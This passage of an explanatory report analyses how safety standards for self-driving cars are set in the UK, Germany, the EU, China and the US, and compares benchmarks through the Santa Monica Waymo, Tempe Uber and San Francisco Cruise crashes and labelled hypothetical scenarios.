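Ruling out at-fault crashes looks like the strictest option, because even careful people occasionally cause a crash. The average driver is probably the easiest benchmark to measure. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the specifics. In January 2022 the Law Commissions recommended that the law require ministers to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

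Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles. These are framed "with a view to securing" that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would have been without those vehicles.

A fleet can achieve either result without the other. Suppose that average drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles and careful drivers have 60. A fleet with 80 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers mile for mile, but it wouldn't be as safe as a careful driver. A fleet with 55 would be safer than a careful driver, but it could still increase the number of crashes if it led to a lot of extra driving:

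| Invented example | Without the fleet | With the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven by people | 100 million | 60 million |
| Miles driven by the fleet | 0 | 100 million |
| Injury crashes, human driving | 100 | 60 |
| Injury crashes, fleet | 0 | 55 |
| Total injury crashes | 100 | 115 |
| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | 100 | 72 |

The extra 60 million miles could come from people who used to take the train and from cars driving empty between fares. Total crashes rise by 15% while crashes per mile fall by 28%. Section 2 doesn't specify which of these measures of road safety has to improve.

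The Act also compares road safety with what it would otherwise have been, not with its level today. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022–2024. If safer roads and better human driving achieve much of that, a fleet that easily beats today's drivers might add little by then. (Automated vehicles may contribute to the fall themselves, which would make their effect harder to separate.)

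Before authorising a vehicle, the Secretary of State must conclude that it can drive itself safely, meaning to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The principles guide the judgment about safety, but neither aim is a test that an individual car has to pass. The safety judgment also depends on place and circumstances, so a car could qualify in one town but not in another.

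The Secretary of State may also suspend or withdraw authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, even if the fleet's crash rate is low.

The Act introduces a fleet comparison after deployment. Section 38 requires the Secretary of State to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish a report every year. The draft principles commit the government to assessing both of the Act's aims as part of that work. The consequences of a bad report are less clear. The main grounds in section 8 for withdrawing an authorisation without the company's agreement concern the vehicle's own conduct and compliance, not whether road safety improves overall. Ministers could still respond by rewriting the principles or adding requirements.

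This part of the Act was not yet in force in mid-June 2026, and ministers can't authorise any vehicle under it until a statement of principles takes effect. The consultation on the draft statement closed on 9 September 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final text.

### What the British draft asks for

The draft of 17 June 2026 sets a minimum standard of equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The Act would allow a higher standard, but the government argues that nobody has defined a measurable one. It also expects that going beyond the UN rules would delay deployment and any resulting reduction in deaths. Some respondents thought the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. In government-commissioned workshops, people accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, though they often found the phrase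 "careful and competent" ambiguous.

Under Principle 10 of the draft, the human driving data a company uses for comparison should come from comparable places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's published crash rates wouldn't meet that description, because they compare its cars with all drivers in certain American cities. The government cites Waymo's results only as evidence that current deployments do better than an average driver, and warns that other companies' systems may differ.

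Since nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive, law-abiding people drive, Principle 10 probably pushes companies towards simulated drivers and behaviour-based tests.

Under Principle 6, which covers risk transfer, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A system that saved many car passengers but killed more pedestrians could therefore fail to meet the principle even if total deaths fell. The word "disproportionate" allows some increase, and the draft doesn't set a limit.

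### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

Some people wanted the principles to include a number, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a match with the safest few per cent of them. The government had several reasons for leaving this out:

- **Too little driving:** Britain has no large self-driving fleet, and pilots will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets a statistical target.
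- **No reliable benchmark:** crash risk varies between types of road, official statistics may miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems with their data. The national trend is sound enough, but local comparisons are less reliable.
- **Results that arrive too late:** a crash rate is known only after the cars have been driving, while ministers must decide before they start.
- **Difficulty choosing the level:** a target could be so strict that no system meets it, which would postpone the benefits.

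These are good reasons not to use a crash rate, or a fixed multiple such as "ten times safer than people", as an entry test. They are much weaker reasons for leaving a number out of the yearly review. The Waymo team estimates that detecting a halving of injury crashes takes about 15 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in about a month. The British figure would differ, but a successful commercial fleet could plausibly reach it within a few years. The government could then set a target for injury crashes in its monitoring rules, though it would have to wait far longer to test a target for deaths.

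### Germany's positive risk balance and EU law

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving based its standard on total harm rather than on a description of a good driver. Under its second guideline, quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless Vehicles Will Be Here as Soon as They Are Safe Enough* (2019), licensing is justified only if automated driving promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers usually call it "positive risk balance".

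One way to write the test is:

Σ(w × a) < Σ(w × h)

Here a is the automated system's rate of one type of harm per mile, h is the human rate for the same harm, and w is the weight given to that harm. The guideline does not set the weights or the human rates. Suppose people cause 50 broken bones for each death, and a system halves deaths but doubles broken bones. The system passes if a death counts as much as 200 broken bones, but fails if a death counts as much as 20.

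Which human drivers are used as the benchmark matters just as much. An industry white paper published by BMW Group compares automated driving with "average human driving performance". Waymo's injury record would probably meet that benchmark in the cities where it operates, but that wouldn't show that its cars meet the UN or British standard.

The commission did limit this kind of arithmetic. The same guideline puts the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations" and sets the goal of reducing harm until none is left. Lowering total harm is therefore a minimum requirement, and shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians would fit badly with the rest of the guideline.

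It also depends only on what automated driving "promises", so a regulator has to rely on a forecast. Open Road Law Blog observed in 2019 that most of those involved already believed the promise had been fulfilled. No driverless fleet had driven nearly enough miles to show that.

An existing European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles instead requires manufacturers to document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to its occupants and other road users. That phrase doesn't refer to a human driver, so officials have to decide what is reasonable. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval rules soon after the regulation is adopted. Manufacturers would then need approval under the competent and careful standard to sell Level 3 or higher vehicles in the EU.

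### China's more detailed version

China was one of six joint leaders of the work on the global template, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the draft template but adds more detailed provisions. The session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) doesn't list those provisions. More detail could make compliance easier to check, but a company might then design its system to pass the listed tests and pay less attention to unlisted situations.

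### The United States has no federal driving standard

As of late 2026, no federal standard sets a level of driving performance for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech reported in May that no federal safety rule for these systems was in force, and announcements since then describe plans. In July the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA also plans to ask the public how to assess these systems, and eventually expects to choose driving skills it can test objectively and repeatably.

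NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 and will accept them until 31 July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases and driving skills.

Existing federal law applies to driverless cars, but it mostly covers their equipment. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects that create an "unreasonable risk" once the vehicles are on the road. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation. The proposal would not change how well those cars must drive.

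This arrangement made more sense when few driverless cars were on the road. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA expected automated vehicles to remain in testing and development for at least several more years. Waymo alone has since driven more than 271 million rider-only miles, but NHTSA still relies mainly on finding problems after deployment.

American support for the global template doesn't change this, because NHTSA would still have to write its own rule. The competent and careful standard is also hard to apply under self-certification. A European authority can decide whether a safety case is convincing before the cars go on sale, but an American manufacturer would judge its own case unless NHTSA supplied a clear test or an independent reviewer.

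Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, made this objection when NHTSA asked for comments on the template. It accepts comparison with a human driver as a starting point but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants independent checks of safety cases and wants companies to report their systems' mileage as well as their crashes. Those data would help fill the gap in the evidence about Waymo's competitors.

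State and local officials make many of the decisions about where driverless cars may operate, as California's agencies did for Waymo and Cruise. Consumer Reports wants any federal rule to preserve state and local powers. In its December 2024 survey, 52% of American adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how these cars use local roads, while 21% disagreed. Local control lets officials respond to problems around schools or fire crews that a national average would hide. It could also lead neighboring states to disagree about whether the same car is safe enough.

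## How does the choice of benchmark change the verdict on a single crash?

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo cited the crash as evidence that its technology is safe, estimating that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. Critics replied that a careful driver would have slowed down before she appeared. The two sides mainly disagree about which driver to compare the car with.

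### What happened in Santa Monica

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. At about 8:30 am, just after dropping off a passenger in front of the school, the Waymo turned left onto 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph in clear, dry weather. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly, emerging from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

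She had used the right rear door, which faced away from the Waymo, so it probably had no clear view of her getting out. She had also crossed most of the Waymo's width before it hit her, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her.

*Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter College Towns written after a visit to the school, argued that the car was speeding because the limit in front of the school was 15 mph when children were present. The NTSB, however, places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone. At the speeds Waymo gives, the car would have left the 15 mph zone about two seconds before the impact. It could have obeyed both limits by speeding up at an ordinary rate as it left, but its speed inside the 15 mph zone isn't public.

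NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the agency wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in that setting. It asked Waymo how often its cars pass through school zones, how they recognise them, and what the cameras recorded in the 30 seconds before contact. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed the case as ongoing when it was updated in April, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

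### What a quarter of a second was worth

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. In the company's model, a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post doesn't name the model, but it sounds like NIEON.

The stopping equation helps to explain the gap:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

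Waymo hasn't published the braking distance, meaning the distance covered after the brakes take hold, or the deceleration. This estimate assumes that both drivers brake at a constant 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph (2.7 m/s) then takes about 3.2 metres, while slowing to 14 mph (6.3 m/s) takes about 1.2 metres. A car doing 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second, so on these assumptions the robotaxi's whole advantage came from braking about a quarter of a second sooner.

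The next table extends the example with invented inputs. The child becomes visible 6.2 metres ahead in every row, and the response times are chosen so that the first two rows match Waymo's figures.

| Approach speed | Response time | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.40 s (robotaxi) | 3.2 m | Hits the child at 6 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.65 s (attentive person) | 1.3 m | Hits at 14 mph |
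| 17 mph | 1.00 s (slow person) | None | Hits at 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 0.40 s | 1.7 m | Hits at 22 mph |
| 25 mph | 0.65 s | None | Hits at 25 mph |
| 15 mph | 0.40 s | 3.5 m | Stops with 0.7 m to spare |
| 15 mph | 0.65 s | 1.8 m | Hits at 9 mph |
| 10 mph | 0.65 s | 3.3 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 10 mph | 1.00 s | 1.7 m | Stops with 0.5 m to spare |

A person who reacts slowly does better here at 10 mph than the robotaxi does at 17 mph. Speed matters so much because a slower car covers less ground before braking starts and then needs less distance to stop.

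The robotaxi itself would have stopped just short of the child from about 16 mph. That result barely depends on the invented inputs, because a car that has slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph has already lost 88% of its kinetic energy and needs very little more braking to stop. (The table does hold one thing fixed that wouldn't be fixed in reality. A slower car would have been further back when the girl ran out, and she might have been across before it arrived.)

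### Two favourable comparisons, one of them irrelevant

An average crash rate is not enough to judge the Santa Monica crash. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so this one presumably adds one pedestrian injury crash to its record whether the car was blameless or reckless. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records include one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child. Two cases don't show much either without a human rate for the same kind of event.

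People sometimes use "the average driver" more loosely, to mean what an ordinary person would have done on that street. But ordinary people would have done different things. Some would have driven at the 25 mph limit or glanced at a phone, and in the example they hit the girl without braking. Others would have crept past the queue. The Waymo probably did better than many of them, which is some comfort to parents, but that doesn't show that the car drove acceptably.

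Waymo's car compares well with the modelled attentive driver, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The estimate is plausible, since it requires only a modest advantage in reaction time. But it comes from Waymo, whose car hit the child, and outsiders don't have the inputs. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that Waymo should share its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

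The comparison also gives the modelled human the robotaxi's own approach speed, so it can't show whether that speed was right.

### The case that a careful driver would already have slowed

Philip Koopman thinks the main issue is approach speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that a young child appearing between stopped vehicles at school drop-off isn't unusual, and that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk before seeing her. He points out that almost any pedestrian who emerges from behind an SUV does so "suddenly", the word Waymo used. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, and that a careful person might have taken a different route.

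His argument is strong on what the car should have expected. It had just dropped someone off outside the school, so it must already have had information about the drop-off traffic. The hidden door strengthens this point because there may have been no direct sign of the girl, leaving the setting as the only warning.

Koopman's argument is weaker on what the car did. He contrasts a careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but he wrote before the NTSB's preliminary report, which put the car at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. The lower speed doesn't prove the software was being cautious, because the car had recently turned a corner and may still have been accelerating. Waymo's answers to NHTSA could settle this, but they aren't public.

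The 15 mph limit is a standard for judging the robotaxi's speed that was set before the crash. It was meant for driving beside this school when children were about, and the danger was much the same 40 feet past the sign, where the drop-off queue continued. A careful driver could reasonably have stayed at 15 mph until the queue ended. At that speed, the robotaxi in the example would have stopped before reaching the girl.

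An attentive person driving at the same 15 mph would have hit the child at about 9 mph, which is harder than the Waymo did. A careful driver who half expected a child might have reacted sooner, but the Waymo quite possibly drove less carefully than a good driver would have and still did less harm. Whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash depends on how slowly they were going. With the reactions assumed here, they would have had to be going about 13 mph or less.

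### Hindsight, vague duties and empty boulevards

Defenders of Waymo can fairly object to this kind of reasoning because a slightly lower speed would have prevented almost any crash. If the robotaxi would have stopped in time from 16 mph, a critic can say it was going 1 mph too fast, but nobody watching the car approach would have objected to 17 mph while accepting 16.

Assessors can guard against hindsight by judging the car only on what a driver could have known beforehand, and by requiring a clear gap between its speed and a careful driver's. Changing Lanes, whose author supports automated driving, takes the hindsight problem seriously in general but finds it hard to raise here. Visible children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at drop-off time are cues that every experienced driver recognises before anything happens. These cues establish that the car should have taken extra care,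 but not exactly how slowly it should have been going, and sensible assessors could disagree about a difference as small as 15 versus 17 mph.

Critics of the careful-driver standard also say that its duties are too vague to program, and Koopman's other example illustrates the problem. Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as a driver opened it, and the company said that contact was unavoidable. Koopman suggests that a careful person might have slowed or moved left on noticing someone inside a car that had just parked. He may be right, but a robotaxi that did this for every occupied parked vehicle would do it constantly on a busy shopping street, and good drivers surely vary in how often they do so.

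Human drivers also have to follow vague rules. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, but doesn't list those conditions. People learn what it means from instruction, experience and occasional court cases. Changing Lanes makes a similar comparison with doctors and pilots, whose professions have built up shared standards for judging discretion. Software needs more explicit guidance in advance than a person does, so the essay proposes firm rules for places that are easy to identify, such as school zones during operating hours, construction sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. A school-zone rule would have covered the Santa Monica crash if it had applied beyond the area marked by the sign.

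The objection about avoiding complex streets is harder to answer. Changing Lanes predicts that if regulators asked companies to explain their cars' speed after every serious crash, those explanations would become informal expectations, then rules, and then grounds for lawsuits. A company might respond by keeping its cars away from schools and crowds, where any crash would be hard to defend even if the cars were safer than human drivers overall. At the extreme, robotaxis would run only on wide, empty boulevards after midnight. Changing Lanes doesn't expect it to go that far but would still rather not move in that direction.

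Koopman says Waymo arguably should have avoided school drop-offs altogether, because it was already under scrutiny for driving past stopped school buses. But the car in Santa Monica was there because somebody wanted a ride to the school. If robotaxis had refused the trip, a person would probably have driven it instead, and might have been in a hurry. Keeping robotaxis away from a place protects the people there only if the traffic that replaces them is safer or lighter.

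Regulators could better guard against this drift by committing in advance not to infer fault just from a crash in a difficult place, as Changing Lanes recommends. Companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and investigators would judge that conduct. Some people consider this unfair because nobody can demand the same record from a human driver. The essay convincingly replies that investigators would inspect a human driver's perceptions too if they could. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's planned path and its predictions of where other people would go, which could show whether the software allowed for someone stepping out of that queue.

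### Tempe, where the software saw her and didn't stop

The first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car is an easier case. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The NTSB's final report in 2019 found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

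A car doing 40 mph, with the braking and response time of the attentive person above, needs about 32 metres to stop. At that speed it would cover the distance in under two seconds, and the system had more than three times that long to respond. A person wouldn't have seen Herzberg as early as the car's laser sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

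Both the software and the person supervising it fell short of an attentive driver. They also fell short of a careful driver, who would know that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Koopman and Widen (2024) say in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that any computer driver's model of other people should include this behaviour.

The average-driver benchmark is less decisive. Koopman and Widen note that the death came much sooner than expected from human fatality rates. That is a bad sign, but a single early death could also be bad luck, and the car had a human supervisor, so the record reflects the supervisor as well as the software. The death count gives reason to worry about Uber's programme, but the details of the crash are far more informative because the 5.6 seconds show what went wrong.

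### Cruise, where the verdict changes partway through

The robotaxi's driving looks very different in the two parts of the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise car then set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side-on collision and tried to pull the car out of traffic.

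It isn't clear that a good driver could have avoided the first contact, since the other car put her in the robotaxi's path with very little warning. A strict assessor might ask whether the robotaxi should have slowed when it saw a pedestrian in the next lane with a car heading towards her. The stopping equation would help answer this, but only given reliable figures for when each driver could have seen the danger.

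The dragging is much easier to judge. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) says that a human driver would probably have stopped. A careful driver would certainly have located the woman before moving. This required no unusual reflexes, because the safe course was to stay still.

NIEON would not capture this fault, because it models how someone responds to a conflict only up to the impact, and the worst of the robotaxi's behavior came afterwards. A crash rate would not capture it either, since the Cruise collision would count as one serious-injury crash whether or not the car had moved again. This is a good reason to assess what a car does after a collision separately, as NHTSA is doing in the Santa Monica case, where the Waymo stayed put until a remote worker gave it directions.

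The consequences for Cruise also depended on how truthfully the company reported the crash, which no comparison between drivers measures. Steven Shladover writes in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that California withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after the company failed to give regulators a complete and timely account of the dragging. Cruise paid the woman a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

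### Why a good record doesn't settle fault

Under the definition Koopman and Widen use, a driver is negligent if they fail to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. The test applies to a single occasion, so a clean record can reduce the penalty but doesn't change whether the driver was negligent. Koopman and Widen argue that even saving a thousand lives wouldn't excuse a homicide.

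Even if a fleet halves deaths, there is a case for making its owner pay for individual failures, because the person it injures isn't one of the people it saves. Having to pay might slow the fleet's growth, and so the number of lives it saves, but compensation doesn't require taking the fleet off the road. The prospect of paying also gives the company a reason to fix faults that don't show up in the fleet's average.

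A claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. In Santa Monica, the answer could depend on whose reactions the court considers. If the court decided that 15 mph was the careful speed, it could ask whether this car, with its own fast reactions, would have hit the girl at that speed. In the example, it wouldn't have. If the court imagined a careful human driver instead, it would find that the driver might have hit her anyway. The usual legal approach changes only the careless act and leaves everything else as it was. That would favour the first question and make the robotaxi's quick reactions count against Waymo.

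The girl's own conduct could matter too. Police said she entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). American states treat shared fault differently. If a court valued an injury at $10,000 and assigned 30% of the fault to the injured person, that person would receive $7,000 in most states but nothing in the few that bar claims by anyone partly at fault. Courts generally hold a nine-year-old to the standard of a child of similar age, so her share of the fault would probably be small.

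Dividing blame is a poor way to measure safety, however. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car because it expected that car to turn. When the car kept coming, the robotaxi stopped in its lane, and they collided. The company pointed out that the other driver was more at fault, but the robotaxi could have avoided the crash by waiting a few seconds. Koopman and Widen recommend that a fleet beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

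### Who answers for a computer driver?

Negligence law assumes a person who could have taken more care. In Tempe, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they didn't charge Uber. The car in Santa Monica was empty, so there was no one inside who could have taken more care.

Koopman and Widen propose that the law hold a "computer driver" to the same duty as a human one, and make the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. In their example, a car runs a red light and kills someone on a crosswalk while its passenger sleeps, as the manufacturer's advertising encourages. Arresting the passenger would be absurd. Under their proposal, the court would ask whether a human who drove that way would have been negligent, and if so the manufacturer would be liable. Running the light would normally be enough, because many American courts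 treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself.

Their proposal would make a case like that quick to resolve. The Santa Monica case would take more work, because no traffic violation by the Waymo is known and the family would have to show that 17 mph was too fast in that setting.

The main alternative is product liability, which Germany's ethics commission favoured. The claimant then tries to prove that the vehicle was defective, which for software often means showing that a safer design was feasible. In Santa Monica, the claimant might argue that Waymo could have programmed its cars to keep to 15 mph beside a school queue without causing worse problems elsewhere. Product liability fits the technology well in one respect, because engineers made the relevant choice long before the crash and for every car that runs the software. NHTSA estimates that 3,067 cars were running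 it.

It's also expensive, because proving a software defect would probably require experts, access to confidential records and a long argument about alternatives. Lawyers would have little reason to take on such a case for a few bruises. Koopman and Widen want claimants to have both routes, with ordinary negligence for ordinary crashes. That seems right for small claims, where the injured person would otherwise get nothing or whatever the company chose to offer.

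A company's overall record might matter more in a product case, because a court may consider a design's benefits as well as its risks when deciding whether it is reasonable. Waymo could argue that slower driving would lead to more collisions from behind. But it would still need evidence about that design choice, which an 82% reduction in injury crashes across all its driving wouldn't provide.

The computer-driver proposal sets the duty by what a prudent human would do, so it might excuse a machine that could easily react faster, as long as it isn't slower than a person. Product liability would catch that fault better, which is another reason to keep both.

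### Three crashes, four comparators

The table separates the two parts of the Cruise crash. "Unsettled" means that the public evidence doesn't support a verdict either way.

| Crash | Average driver | Attentive driver | Careful and competent driver | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, 2026 | No verdict; it adds one injury crash to a record far better than the human one | Passes on Waymo's own estimate, 6 mph against 14 mph | Unsettled; extra care was due, but the car's speed choices near the school aren't public | Unsettled; nobody outside Waymo and the government knows how often its cars pass schools or how they drive there |
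| Tempe, 2018 | Unsettled; the death came early, but one death is weak evidence about a rate | Fails, as does the safety operator | Fails; people often cross away from crosswalks | Unsettled; the fleet was small, and people were supervising it |
| San Francisco, 2023: first contact | No verdict; a crash rate counts the involvement whoever caused it | Unsettled; the other car left very little time | Unsettled; it depends on whether the danger in the next lane was visible early enough | Unsettled; Cruise drove too few miles to compare serious injuries |
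| San Francisco, 2023: the dragging | No verdict; a crash rate doesn't count it separately | Fails in the ordinary sense of "attentive", though NIEON doesn't cover conduct after an impact | Fails; a careful driver would have stayed still | Unsettled on total harm, though other Cruise cars with the same software could have repeated the mistake |

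## What would happen if every human driver were replaced?

In this scenario, Americans make the same trips on the same roads in the same year, but automated driving systems from one or more companies do all the driving. Pedestrians and cyclists behave as they do now. The table applies three possible death rates to NHTSA's estimate of 36,640 road deaths in 2025.

| Death rate of the automated systems | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per year | Deaths per day |
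|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 1.10 | 36,640 | 100 |
| Half the human rate | 0.55 | 18,320 | 50 |
| A tenth of the human rate | 0.11 | 3,664 | 10 |

If self-driving systems were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the number of deaths wouldn't change, but different people would die. Drunk and sleepy drivers would no longer kill anyone, but software errors would kill as many people as all human drivers do now.

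If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and had a tenth of the human death rate, about 33,000 fewer people would die each year. Ten would still die every day, in crashes involving a few companies' systems. If three companies shared the driving equally, each would be involved in a fatal crash at least three times a day on average. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This*, a Second Thoughts newsletter essay in favour of rapid deployment, predicts that road deaths would become almost as rare as scurvy if AI as good as Waymo's drove most or all cars. But deaths would have to fall by 99% to reach even one a day.

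Halving the death rate is less futuristic than it sounds. If the whole country matched the death rate in Massachusetts, about 19,000 people would die each year with humans still at the wheel, and Rhode Island's rate is lower still, at 0.47. (Other states couldn't simply copy these two, because their roads, speeds and distances from hospital differ.)

### From five cities to every road

The hope of a tenfold improvement rests mainly on Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, about as many as Americans drive in 43 minutes. Waymo drove nearly all of them on city streets in five areas where it rarely snows. Second Thoughts concedes that Waymo was still testing on highways and in snow when the essay appeared in 2025, and that it maps and tests extensively before opening in a new city.

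A self-driving system could do very well in cities and much less well elsewhere. Suppose that 30% of deaths happen on streets like those Waymo uses, and that automation prevents 90% of those deaths but only half of the rest. About 13,900 people would then die each year, or 38 a day, instead of the ten a day expected if it prevented 90% of deaths everywhere. These percentages are made up, but they show that the death toll would depend heavily on how well automation works on roads where there is little evidence.

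The estimate also depends on which type of crash is used. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and if deaths fell by the same percentage, 18 people would die each day. It has 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, and a drop that large would mean five deaths a day. Estimates based on the two known fatal crashes involving Waymos vary even more, from about 4% to 120% of the human rate, or between 1,500 and 45,000 deaths a year.

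Some deaths also fall outside what a robotaxi's record can show. In 2024, about 9,500 of the people who died on US roads were neither in a passenger vehicle nor on foot. Many were on motorcycles, and it's unclear what replacing the driver of a motorcycle would mean.

Replacing every human driver would also change the cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, points out that moving trips into newer conventional cars could by itself make travel significantly safer. People travelling alone would also move from the driver's seat to the back, which might make a crash easier to survive. An estimate of how much better the software drives should exclude these gains, but a health official counting deaths would include them.

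### More driving could use up the gain

The thought experiment assumes that total mileage would stay the same, which is unlikely. A car that needs no driver could take a child to school or a dog to the vet by itself. People who can't drive could travel alone, and commuters might accept a longer journey if they could sleep on the way. Cars can also add miles while waiting for requests. Skeptic recounts complaints from people in Atlanta about riderless Waymos repeatedly circling their cul-de-sac between trips.

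The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefits Estimation Framework*, a report on work done in 2014 and 2015, already called a possible increase in vehicle mileage a significant concern. A small safety gain is easy to lose this way:

| Death rate compared with people | Deaths at today's mileage | Deaths with 30% more mileage | Extra mileage that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 32,976 | 42,869 | 11% |
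| 50% lower | 18,320 | 23,816 | 100% |
| 90% lower | 3,664 | 4,763 | 900% |

Added travel could determine whether total deaths rise or fall if the system is only slightly safer than people. With a system ten times safer, it would hardly affect deaths, though it would still affect congestion. The table probably overstates the harm from empty cars, since they have no occupants who could be killed. It also leaves out the value of the extra trips, which is surely high for a blind person who can travel to work independently for the first time.

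Shared rides, however, could reduce mileage. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard expect people to buy contracts for transport instead of owning cars that sit unused 95% of the time. That would probably mean fewer cars, but mileage would fall only if people shared trips, because one car in use all day can travel further than several that are mostly parked.

### What changes when the other drivers go

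Waymo's cars built their safety record among human drivers, so it may understate how safe they would be if they shared the road only with each other. In most of Waymo's recent injury and airbag crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo. If removing human drivers prevented three-quarters of its injury crashes, its injury-crash rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.17 per million miles, about 96% below the human benchmark.

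Automated cars could also predict each other more easily and share their planned movements. But there would still be pedestrians, who might learn that any car will stop if they step in front of it. Software faults shared across the fleet could also cause crashes that haven't appeared in today's small fleets.

Replacing every human driver would take years. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on governing these vehicles, says the cars in use take about 15 years to turn over completely. During that time, automated cars would have to cope with people who cut in front of them, expecting the cars to give way. People would have to anticipate automated cars stopping when a human driver wouldn't, without a driver's face or gestures to read.

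Self-driving cars might be safer if everyone else behaved more predictably. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that if governments can change everybody's behaviour, they should do it now and save the lives immediately. The benefits of such changes should therefore be counted separately from those of replacing human drivers. If a city fenced off its pavements when robotaxis arrived, for example, part of any fall in deaths should be attributed to the fences.

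### Replacing some drivers instead of all of them

If automated cars replace average driving, the share of deaths they prevent equals their share of mileage multiplied by their reduction in the death rate. Cars that drove 10% of all miles and had an 80% lower death rate would prevent 8% of deaths. But the result depends heavily on which drivers they replace, because a minority of drivers cause a large share of the deaths.

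Suppose that the most dangerous drivers do one-tenth of all driving but cause half of all deaths. The table compares replacing every driver with replacing only those drivers, assuming for simplicity that each death is caused by a single driver.

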